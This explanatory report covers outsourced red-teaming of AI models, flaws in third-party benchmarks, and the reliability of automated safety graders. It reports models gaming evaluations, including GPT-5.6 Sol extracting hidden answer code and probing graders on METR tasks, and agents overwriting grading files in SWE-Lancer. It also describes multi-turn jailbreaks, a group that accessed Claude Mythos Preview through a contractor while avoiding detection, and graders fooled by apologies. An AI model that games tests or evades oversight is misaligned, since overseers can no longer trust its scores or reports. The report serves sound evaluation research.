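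Hiring outsiders can sometimes improve red-teaming. One outsourced red-teamer in China had ChatGPT rewrite scraped misinformation into many convincing variants. His colleagues adopted the method, and he says the red team then began to pull ahead in exercises that the defenders had dominated.

### What outsiders can add

A developer cannot employ a specialist in every field where people use its model. A physician who also works on machine learning told Singh and colleagues that models' results on medical exam questions do not reflect the practice of medicine, and that practitioners know where the models are likely to fail. Local knowledge can be just as useful. At a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, a community college student got a generic answer when she asked a model about her small home town in India, a question the developer's own staff would probably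 never have thought to ask.

Outsiders may also be more inventive. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for bugs along the same lines, and so fall into the developers' "defense trap". Outside firms can also compare models from different developers. When Scale AI tried 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, produced a violation 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. Rivals would have less reason to believe the same comparison if a developer ran it.

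### From threat model to task sheet

A full threat model describes an attack from beginning to end. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an AI assistant that can read and send a company's email. The threat model for this assistant covers what it can do, who might attack it and how much they know, which weakness they would exploit, what damage would follow, and how the company might prevent it.

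Contractors may receive much less. A risk-management expert who red-teamed a Chinese government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms. A chatbot could pass this test and still explain something dangerous in words not on the list.

In-house staff can also be confined to narrow tasks. An employee of a large social media platform told Ren and colleagues that the four people on his team each monitored a set of keywords and discussed only those words. But an employee can usually find whoever wrote the list and ask what it is for, which is harder for a contractor who deals only with an agency.

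Open instructions also have drawbacks. In an early red-teaming study, Anthropic told crowdworkers to get its model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and let them decide what counted as harmful. This can uncover harms that nobody had listed, but Anthropic has also observed that members of the public who red-team a model tend to find general types of harm and seldom test a clear threat in a high-risk area. The DEF CON organisers gave participants 21 categories of harm so they would not miss known problems. But a practitioner who likes such lists admitted that people lean on them even when encouraged to look further.

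### What the pay rewards

Some developers pay crowdworkers to complete a set number of conversations in which the model misbehaves, so workers earn more per hour by repeating whatever succeeded last time. In Anthropic's study, some workers wrote a template asking for a term that insulted a given group and started with a given letter, then went through the groups and letters. With ten groups and 26 letters, a worker could produce 260 attacks that all test roughly the same weakness.

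One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees described the result as an "emphasis on fast work, not quality work". The researchers think shortcuts are inevitable when people are trying to make a living from badly paid tasks. Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but it probably doesn't encourage difficult attacks, since a contractor who spends three days on a promising idea may have nothing to show the client.

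### Who decides whether an answer is harmful

Practitioners disagree about how much expertise red-teamers need. One complained to Singh and colleagues that third-party recruiters supply people with no knowledge of AI or testing, and asked why anyone should trust their results. Another, an expert in auditing algorithms, felt that specialists like her were less representative of the people who would use the tools. Both may be right, because different harms take different knowledge to recognise. Telling whether instructions for making a pathogen would work requires expertise, but a virologist who can do that may not recognise an insult in another country's slang.

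Workers also need to see enough of the conversation. In the breaks that Anthropic accepted from Trajectory Labs, each request looked innocent on its own. If a vendor had split those conversations up and sent each message to a different worker, every worker could reasonably have marked theirs as harmless.

Even workers who know the subject and see the whole conversation will disagree about some answers. Singh and colleagues contrast risks that people define similarly, such as leaking private information, with disputed ones, such as unfairness. Suppose ten workers rate a joke about a religious minority, and only the two who belong to that minority call it harmful. A majority vote would record the joke as harmless, and an average would give it a harm score of 20%, the same as an innocuous answer that two careless workers flagged by mistake.

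Adversarial Nibbler, which describes a public red-teaming project for image generators, argues that researchers should expect such disagreement and account for it in their analysis. In the example, that would mean publishing the split and saying who was on each side. Many companies instead write a policy and tell workers to apply it. This makes sense for computer code that either breaks into a system or doesn't. For offensive speech, one practitioner objected that making workers follow a policy "erases their own values". A company that recruits workers in many countries for their different perspectives loses much of that benefit if they all have to apply a definition from head office.

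### What a headcount says about coverage

OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, that more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries had tested it, speaking 45 languages between them. The group was broad, but 100 people is only a little over two per language. Most of them presumably spoke English, so some of the other languages may have had a single tester. Covering the 21 DEF CON categories in all 45 languages would have meant 945 combinations, or more than nine per person, before anyone tried a second attack on any of them. The number of languages spoken also doesn't show how many people tested the model in each one.

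The number of prompts sent during red-teaming can be hard to interpret. Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests in 74 hours come to about 88 an hour, so software probably sent many of them. Readers would learn more from a list of which harms testers tried to elicit, in which languages, for how long, and with what success. Even that list could not establish that a model is safe. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that nobody uses a red team to prove safety, because that takes a separate stage of measurement.

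### Pressure and confidentiality

Red-teamers who work outside the product team can still face pressure. Ren and colleagues interviewed two outsourced red-teamers, and both had felt pushed to let the blue team, the defenders, win. One said his boss was dropping hints by the fifth day of testing, because a win for the defenders would avoid trouble later. The other said furious leaders ordered the team to stop after he broke into a weather-prediction system through a back door and paused its sensors.

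This evidence comes from only two people, and in-house testers described friction too. An engineer who tested a virtual try-on app mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. Timing may explain part of the problem, since eleven interviewees said that red-teaming started only after the software was built, when serious findings are expensive to fix. A contractor who hopes for more work has a reason to find fewer of them, and the final report doesn't have to mention that anyone called off the attacks.

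Developers ask red-teamers to sign non-disclosure agreements so they can safely share unfinished models. Singh and colleagues found that these agreements can also keep information from the developer. Contracted red-teamers often decided not to raise a safety issue with the company that hired them, because they might later want to discuss it in public and feared breaking the agreement.

Companies also rarely told these consultants what they had done about the problems the consultants found. One consultant said it wasn't clear whether the developer had changed anything in response to his team's work. A red-teamer in this position can't easily tell whether a system card describes the outcome of their work fairly. If it doesn't, the agreement may stop them from correcting it.

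### Effects on the workers

Concern about the people who do this work predates most red-teaming contracts. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on outsourced workers whose job was to make ChatGPT less toxic. Red-teamers not only read harmful material but also have to provoke it, often by playing the part of someone who wants it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) treats this interaction as a mental health hazard in its own right. It recommends more secure employment and a "de-roling" routine after each session to help red-teamers leave the part behind.

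In June 2026, Ticong reported in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* that Meta's contractors had allegedly used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on rival companies' chatbots. The contractors presumably had to write as troubled children for much of the working day.

Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support. One outsourced red-teamer said, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". An employee of another company described how men who were uncomfortable testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other tasks or left. Managers gradually gave the work to women, who they thought were less likely to quit. These interviews can't show how common or severe the harm is. But more than half of the interviewees had less than a year of red-teaming experience. When people leave, a developer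 loses what they had learned about attacking its models.

### The Mythos Preview access case

Every contractor who tests an unreleased model needs access to it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg's source showed reporters screenshots and gave a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

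According to a Bloomberg report quoted by Slashdot, a technology news site, one member of the group had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, which gave them permission to use models and evaluation software. The group then guessed the new model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier ones. They knew the format from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up that works with several leading developers. The group therefore relied on weaknesses connected with two different suppliers.

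The source said the group wanted to play with new models. To keep Anthropic from noticing, the source said, the group had avoided cybersecurity prompts and built simple websites instead. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

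The group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model did so through an evaluation contractor, according to Bloomberg. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), for *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, but a shorter list of customers would not have closed the contractor route. Bloomberg's source also said that the group could reach many other unreleased Anthropic models. If that is true, the contractor's permission probably covered far more than the job required. Bloomberg withheld the vendor's name for security reasons, and the published accounts do not establish whether Anthropic granted too much access or the vendor failed to control it.

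## How far can a benchmark built by an outside firm be trusted?

A developer can run a benchmark built by an outside firm instead of devising every test itself, and report the score beside those of rival models. The score depends on the questions, the answer key, the scoring program and the terms on which the firm worked. Most people who rely on the score can inspect very little of this.

### From commission to score

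*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes four ways to produce a test. A government institute can build it alone, the institute can build it with contracted experts, a government or company can fund a third party to build it independently, or the developer can build its own. Developers have an interest in favourable tests, and third parties that need repeat business from them may come to share that interest. But much of the necessary expertise is in private companies, so excluding those companies would make the tests worse.

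FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. It went through all the usual steps. Epoch found a sponsor and recruited more than 60 mathematicians to write unpublished problems with answers that a program could check. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem. A contract settled who owned the problems and who could see the solutions. When Epoch runs the test, the model can write and execute code, and once it has used 660,000 tokens (short chunks of text), it must submit an answer in its next message.

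The table shows what each party can usually inspect.

| Step | The developer under test | The builder | Anyone else who relies on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Knows the terms if it is the sponsor | Knows the terms | Knows only what the other two disclose |
| Writing | Sees the finished questions if its contract allows | Sees every draft and knows who wrote it | Sees a few samples, or everything if the benchmark is public |
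| Checking | Can recheck any answers it holds | Sees the reviewers' comments and disagreements | Sees an error rate, if the builder publishes one |
| Licensing | Knows its own rights | Knows everyone's rights | Sees any published terms |
| Running | Sees full transcripts of its own runs | Sees full transcripts of the runs it conducts | Sees a score and sometimes sample transcripts |

Some benchmark builders publish their questions so that anyone can inspect them. But developers train models on text from the internet, which may then include the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Keeping the questions private reduces that risk but leaves outsiders dependent on the builder's own checks.

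### Wrong answers and broken scoring

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. It examined whether completing each task requires the intended ability, and whether the scoring correctly recognises a completed task. Seven benchmarks had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

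Some benchmarks have had large flaws. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer service test, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is to leave the booking alone. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% and beat one based on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could overwrite the files that graded it and score 100% without solving anything. OSWorld, which tests whether models can use a computer, underestimated agents because websites it relied on had changed since its release. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in one section and lowered a leading agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

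CVE-Bench is a safety-relevant benchmark that tests whether agents can attack vulnerable web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, then times the reply. The benchmark's scoring program checked that the pause command appeared in the database log, but not that the database had executed it, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its request. This inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Overstating a model's hacking ability might lead a developer to restrict it unnecessarily. A hacking test that decayed like OSWorld would be more dangerous, because it would make a model look safer than it is.

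Humanity's Last Exam tests general knowledge and reasoning with 2,500 expert questions. The Center for AI Safety and the data-labour company Scale AI built it, and all the auditors listed in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) worked at Scale AI. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had outside experts check each question and compared the answer key with repeated attempts by several models. Their own reviewers made the final decisions. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689.

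Some of those revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores, so the figures don't show that nearly three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The change in scores gives a better estimate. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 9.95 percentage points overall and by 38.04 points on those whose wording or answer the reviewers had changed. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 26% of the text-only questions (9.95 ÷ 38.04). Most of the other models' scores give nearly the same share. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose models the exam ranks, but Alibaba's own model gained less from the corrections than four of its six rivals did.

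FrontierMath had even more errors, although expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson reported in *FrontierMath* (2024) that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models ranked in much the same order on the new version, but all scored higher.

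The errors had already affected a published conclusion. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and allowed for 10% to be cautious. It estimated that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond current models. Models had by then solved 57%. If 42% contained errors, very few sound problems may have remained unsolved.

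### Errors in safety benchmarks

Tests of how a model behaves can be harder to score than mathematics tests because there may be no single right answer. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major faults in 42.2% of the safety and alignment tasks, the highest share among the nine fields, compared with 13.2% of the mathematics tasks. About half the faults it flagged in the safety and alignment tasks concerned scoring.

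The tool flagged major faults in 42.2% of safety tasks, but the true share is probably lower. When Wang and colleagues compared the tool's findings with lists of known faults in three other benchmarks, only 41% to 58% of the findings clearly matched. Some of the rest were real faults that the lists had missed. If half the safety flags are right, about one safety task in five has a major fault. This is a rough guess because none of the three benchmarks was a safety test.

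Smaller audits show more clearly what goes wrong. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes an audit of 24 benchmarks for alignment failures. Eight had a defect that could change whether an item counted as a failure. One of these benchmarks tests for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give in to a user's mistaken opinion. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 44 of 50 trivia questions wrong even when the user had offered no opinion, so most of its supposed sycophancy was lack of knowledge.

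*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) covers six benchmarks in which a model must judge whether something is safe in the situation shown. The builders of one benchmark took the safe pictures from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones from the web, so a program could sort the pictures correctly from the files' metadata, without any information about the scene.

Some disputed labels reflect different policies more than mistakes. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that human auditors overturned labels in BeaverTails and ToxicChat, two datasets of harmful and harmless text, at rates of 14.67% and 14.44%. Three auditors had to agree on each change. They applied safety policies from OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons, so a label they judged wrong may have been correct under the dataset builder's own policy. They also reviewed only labels that an AI tool had already disputed, so they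 could not catch mistakes the tool shared.

Auditors make mistakes too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) documents five kinds of error that one team made in its own audit of five safety benchmarks, none of which readers could have detected from the reported numbers. This is a single small case study, but it is a good reason to publish an audit's code along with its error rate.

### What OpenAI paid for and what the mathematicians knew

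When Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support. Earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew wide attention to the missing disclosure. Many people had assumed that only Epoch could see the problems. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements and had been told not to email about the problems or put them into online editing tools. Epoch had told some of them that an AI laboratory was providing money, but not which one. Many did not know that a laboratory was providing money at all.

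Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the questions, and all the solutions except those for a 50-problem holdout set, which Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

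Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, had replied to the post, "We made a mistake." He said the contract barred Epoch from disclosing who funded the work, or that OpenAI had access to the data, until around o3's launch. But according to the later clarification, the contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. So the contract explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI, but not why so many of the mathematicians did not know of any industry sponsor.

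None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and OpenAI's staff denied using them to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test on the holdout set. Commenters on the post pointed out that even without training on the problems, a company that holds the questions and answers can test dozens of experimental models on them and keep whichever design does best, while its rivals have to wait for Epoch to test a finished model.

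The holdout set is a useful but limited safeguard. If a model can solve 25% of such problems, chance alone could move its score on 50 of them by 12 points in either direction. A holdout of that size would expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it could miss a modest advantage.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and added a conflict-of-interest statement to the original announcement. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now states near the top that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Its *Our Funding* lists grants and donations with their amounts, including $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath.

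FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, and no similar concealment seems to have come to light for a widely used safety benchmark. But a developer could agree to the same terms with the builder of a safety test, and readers of the system card would have no way of knowing. Even some of the people who wrote FrontierMath's questions did not know about the agreement.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

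Even a benchmark with sound questions and an honest sponsor can produce very different numbers depending on how the evaluator scores it. In June 2026, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own set of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes about half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the model takes. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate, which generally falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

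GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it.

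METR's usual practice is to count such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

These estimates run from about a day and a half of a person's work to nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years.

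To see how the gap can become so wide, suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts and scores only the other four. A test set usually contains few very long tasks, so the results on them largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. In METR's test, discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

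Each method has a defensible purpose. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved within the rules, but a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly. Discarding those attempts avoids guessing whether it could, but makes the model look too capable if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although breaking into a grading system is an ability a safety evaluator should want to know about.

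METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It could classify only the cheating it detected, and it thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. The builder also has some responsibility for cheating that exploits bugs in the test environment. METR built and ran the tasks and published all three results, so readers could see how much depended on the scoring rule. A developer that published only the first row would have reported a real result but given readers a false sense of precision.

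The scoring rule mattered for a safety decision. METR was assessing whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. That ability is relevant to the highest risk level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous abilities to safeguards. METR concluded that the model could not do this. Without a reliable horizon, METR based its conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report before publication.

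### Corrections and withdrawals in 2026

Epoch found the errors in FrontierMath through its own review, announced them and published new scores. Responsibility was less clear for two benchmarks of programming ability, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Both take tasks from real software projects. The model has to fix a bug or add a feature, and it succeeds if its code passes hidden tests.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained many unfair tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each candidate task, and *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described the 500 that passed as "verified to be non-problematic by our human annotators". In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a new audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. The auditors found serious faults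 in 59.4% of them. For example, one set of tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. But the best score at the time was 80.9%, which left only about 95 of the 500 tasks unsolved. As models improve, faulty tasks tend to make up a growing share of the ones they still fail, and the score becomes less informative about the models. OpenAI also found that its own model and those of Anthropic and Google could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had built.

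The next day, a LessWrong user who had audited 100 of the new benchmark's tasks published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The user argued that many tests barely checked the required feature, and that one set of tests would reject a correct solution because the tests preserved a bug from the original project. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review had found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers had found 249.

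By then, the best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because the tests were too lenient or the models had seen the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

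These are capability benchmarks, but OpenAI says such results inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under the Preparedness Framework. Others had relied on OpenAI's advice or on Scale AI's work. The Center for AI Safety adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard, partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

OpenAI took responsibility for its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro by retracting it, but it could not take responsibility for the tasks, which were Scale AI's. OpenAI's published audit contains no response from Scale AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited the whole benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. He said he had reported the problem to the benchmark's public code repository and received no reply.

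## How often do automated graders misjudge safety?

Ordinary software can check whether a model's code passes a test but not whether an answer about poisons would help a poisoner, so developers leave most such decisions to automated graders. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four common safety graders on 100 model responses, half of them harmful. The best grader missed one of the 50 harmful responses, and the worst missed 25.

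Even a single grader's error rate varies. It may do well on requests about violence and badly on financial advice, and its verdict may change when someone rewords its instructions or rewrites the same response as a story.

### From a transcript to a percentage

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, ran a test that follows the usual procedure:

1. Zhang sent 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, to six models and saved the transcripts.
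2. The rubric defined a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that enables the harm.
3. A grader prompt combined the rubric with the request and the response. It told the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, how to go about the task and asked for a verdict and a reason in a fixed format.
4. Software extracted the verdict from the grader's reply. It could not read 4.6% of the replies, and Zhang left those out.
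5. The share of "harmful" verdicts became the model's score.

Some graders give a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so someone has to choose a threshold. When Anthropic's grader scored transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that a model knew it was being tested, the company counted transcripts that scored 6 or more. A threshold of 7 would have made the percentage of transcripts counted the same or lower.

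Most published scores rest on one version of the grader prompt. Zhang wrote 12 versions with the same rubric and had the same grader apply them all. The share of responses graded harmful for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Phrasing mattered more than design choices, such as whether the grader checks a response claim by claim. Rephrasing a prompt without changing its design shifted DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

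The problem was much smaller for the most dangerous requests. The harmful rate varied between prompts by only 4.3 percentage points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime, compared with 39.6 for copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Averaged over the six models, the total harmful rate ranged from about 6% to 18%, and copyright alone could account for roughly ten points of that twelve-point difference. Zhang suspects that people could reasonably disagree about many of the copyright responses, such as paraphrases of protected text.

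Still, the wording of the grader's prompt changed which model looked safer in some comparisons. The grader marked 5.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses as harmful and 7.9% of GLM-5's with one prompt, but 16.8% and 15.0% with another. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording was most accurate.

### Why high agreement can mean very little

Researchers usually measure a grader's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with those of people who have read the same responses. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of responses on which both give the same verdict, but it is misleading when harm is rare. If people judge 5% of the responses harmful, a grader that flags nothing agrees with them 95% of the time while missing every harmful response.

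Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the grader and the people had each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the grader that flags nothing, the chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so κ = (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.

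The table compares this grader with two other imaginary ones on 1,000 responses, of which 50 are harmful.

| What the grader flags | Raw agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 25 harmful responses and 10 harmless ones | 96.5% | 50% | 98.9% | 0.57 |
| 45 harmful responses and 40 harmless ones | 95.5% | 90% | 95.8% | 0.64 |

The grader in the bottom row catches 90% of the harmful responses, yet its raw agreement is barely higher than that of the grader that flags nothing. κ separates the two clearly, but it gives equal weight to a missed harmful response and a false alarm, even though a person can check a false alarm and nobody may ever look at a miss. κ also depends on how common harm is in the test set. Readers would learn more from a system card that gave sensitivity and specificity than from one that gave κ alone.

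κ is useful for comparing rubrics, though. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had a model grade students' short answers to science questions. When it could only choose between correct and incorrect, it matched the human labels 76% of the time. With five categories, it matched them 57% of the time. Some of that drop was inevitable, since five categories leave more room for error, but κ also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. A detailed rubric can look more rigorous and still produce less reliable scores.

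### Obvious harms and disputed ones

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six graders on GPT-4o-mini's responses. In 300 cases, the user wanted advice in a regulated field such as finance, or an automated decision about a person, such as whether to hire them. In another 56, the request concerned violence, self-harm, crime or a similar subject. The graders answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it carried enough warnings.

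With more than two graders, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which they interpret much like κ. On the violence requests in English, the graders gave the same safety verdict 92% of the time, and alpha was 0.60. On the advice requests, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

One grader probably caused most of that disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not be giving it. Six graders make 15 pairs, and Haiku is in five of them, so its disagreement alone could reduce raw agreement to 67% even if the other five graders always agreed with each other. Haiku's ratings reflect a defensible policy. The people who write the rubric should decide whether a chatbot may estimate someone's credit score, because adding more graders will not settle that question.

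Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the material into five other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one answer safe in English but rated its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, which the English version lacked too. For the violence requests, alpha on safety fell from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu, while raw agreement fell only from 92% to 90%. The graders agreed most about things they could find in the text, such as whether a response to a violent request was a refusal, where alpha was about 0.9 in every language. This study had no human labels either, so it measures how consistent the graders were, not how often they were right.

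The most favourable recent evidence comes from Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*. They collected 534 items in eight sets, six of which covered undesirable output such as malicious code and incitement to physical harm. They started with 37 general-purpose models and five styles of grader prompt, then dropped the weaker ones. The best combination, GPT-4o with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. When they ran the leading graders five times on the same items, the verdicts matched at least 95.5% of the time. They concluded that automated graders are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks.

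That conclusion seems fair for obvious cases, but 0.96 is the best of 36 combinations on fairly easy material. All the items were in English, none involved a long conversation, and one person wrote all the labels. About half the items were undesirable. A grader that catches 96% of harmful responses and passes 96% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.96 on a balanced set. If only 5% of 10,000 responses were harmful, the same grader would flag 480 harmful responses and 380 harmless ones. Its F1 would fall to about 0.71, and 44% of its flags would be false alarms, which would inflate the reported harmful rate unless somebody corrected for them.

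Graders made specifically for safety are not necessarily better. Biskupski and Kleber found that they did worse on average than a general-purpose model of similar size, mainly because they could not adapt to new criteria. Among the general-purpose models, though, Llama 3.3 sometimes refused to grade harmful material, and content filters kept the team from fully testing three of OpenAI's reasoning models.

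Agent transcripts, which may contain hundreds of actions, are harder to grade than single answers. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released software for testing graders and tried it on four. They took agent transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, and edited some to break the rubric and others to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations, while the other three missed 2 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly failed 4 of the 16 transcripts that satisfied the rubric, and the others wrongly failed 1 each.

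In another test, Dev and colleagues rewrote responses about national security threats to reverse the correct verdict. On average, the four graders gave the new correct verdict only half the time. The samples were small, with only ten items in the national security test, so each one moved a grader's score by ten percentage points. Still, none of the graders did well on all four benchmarks. The cheapest, Llama 4 Maverick, was generally at least as reliable as the others, so a developer can't assume that its most capable model is its best grader.

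### How researchers test for bias

A grader is biased if a feature irrelevant to safety affects its verdict. Researchers test for this by changing only that feature and checking whether the verdict changes. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 graders this way, using 2,303 pairs of responses. For each pair, the grader picked the safer response or a tie.

The study tested each bias in two ways. The first test paired a response with a slightly altered copy of itself, for which the right verdict is a tie. The second took pairs of responses from two different models, altered all the responses from one model, and measured how much that model's win rate changed.

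Swapping the order of the responses to test for position bias moved win rates by up to 29 percentage points. The most affected grader, Claude 3 Haiku, favoured whichever response came second. The graders differed in which position they favoured, so evaluators usually run each comparison in both orders and average the results.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested the effect of style by adding apologies to responses. In one example, a model had written ten tweets claiming that aircraft spray the public with mysterious chemicals. They added an opening sentence apologizing that a chatbot could not respond to this, and left the tweets in place. GPT-4 Turbo rated responses with such an apology safer than the same responses without one nearly every time. When the responses came from different models, adding an apology raised a model's win rate by up to 15 points.

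Making responses longer without changing their meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points, a much smaller effect than many researchers had assumed. Earlier studies may have found a larger effect because their longer responses also contained more information.

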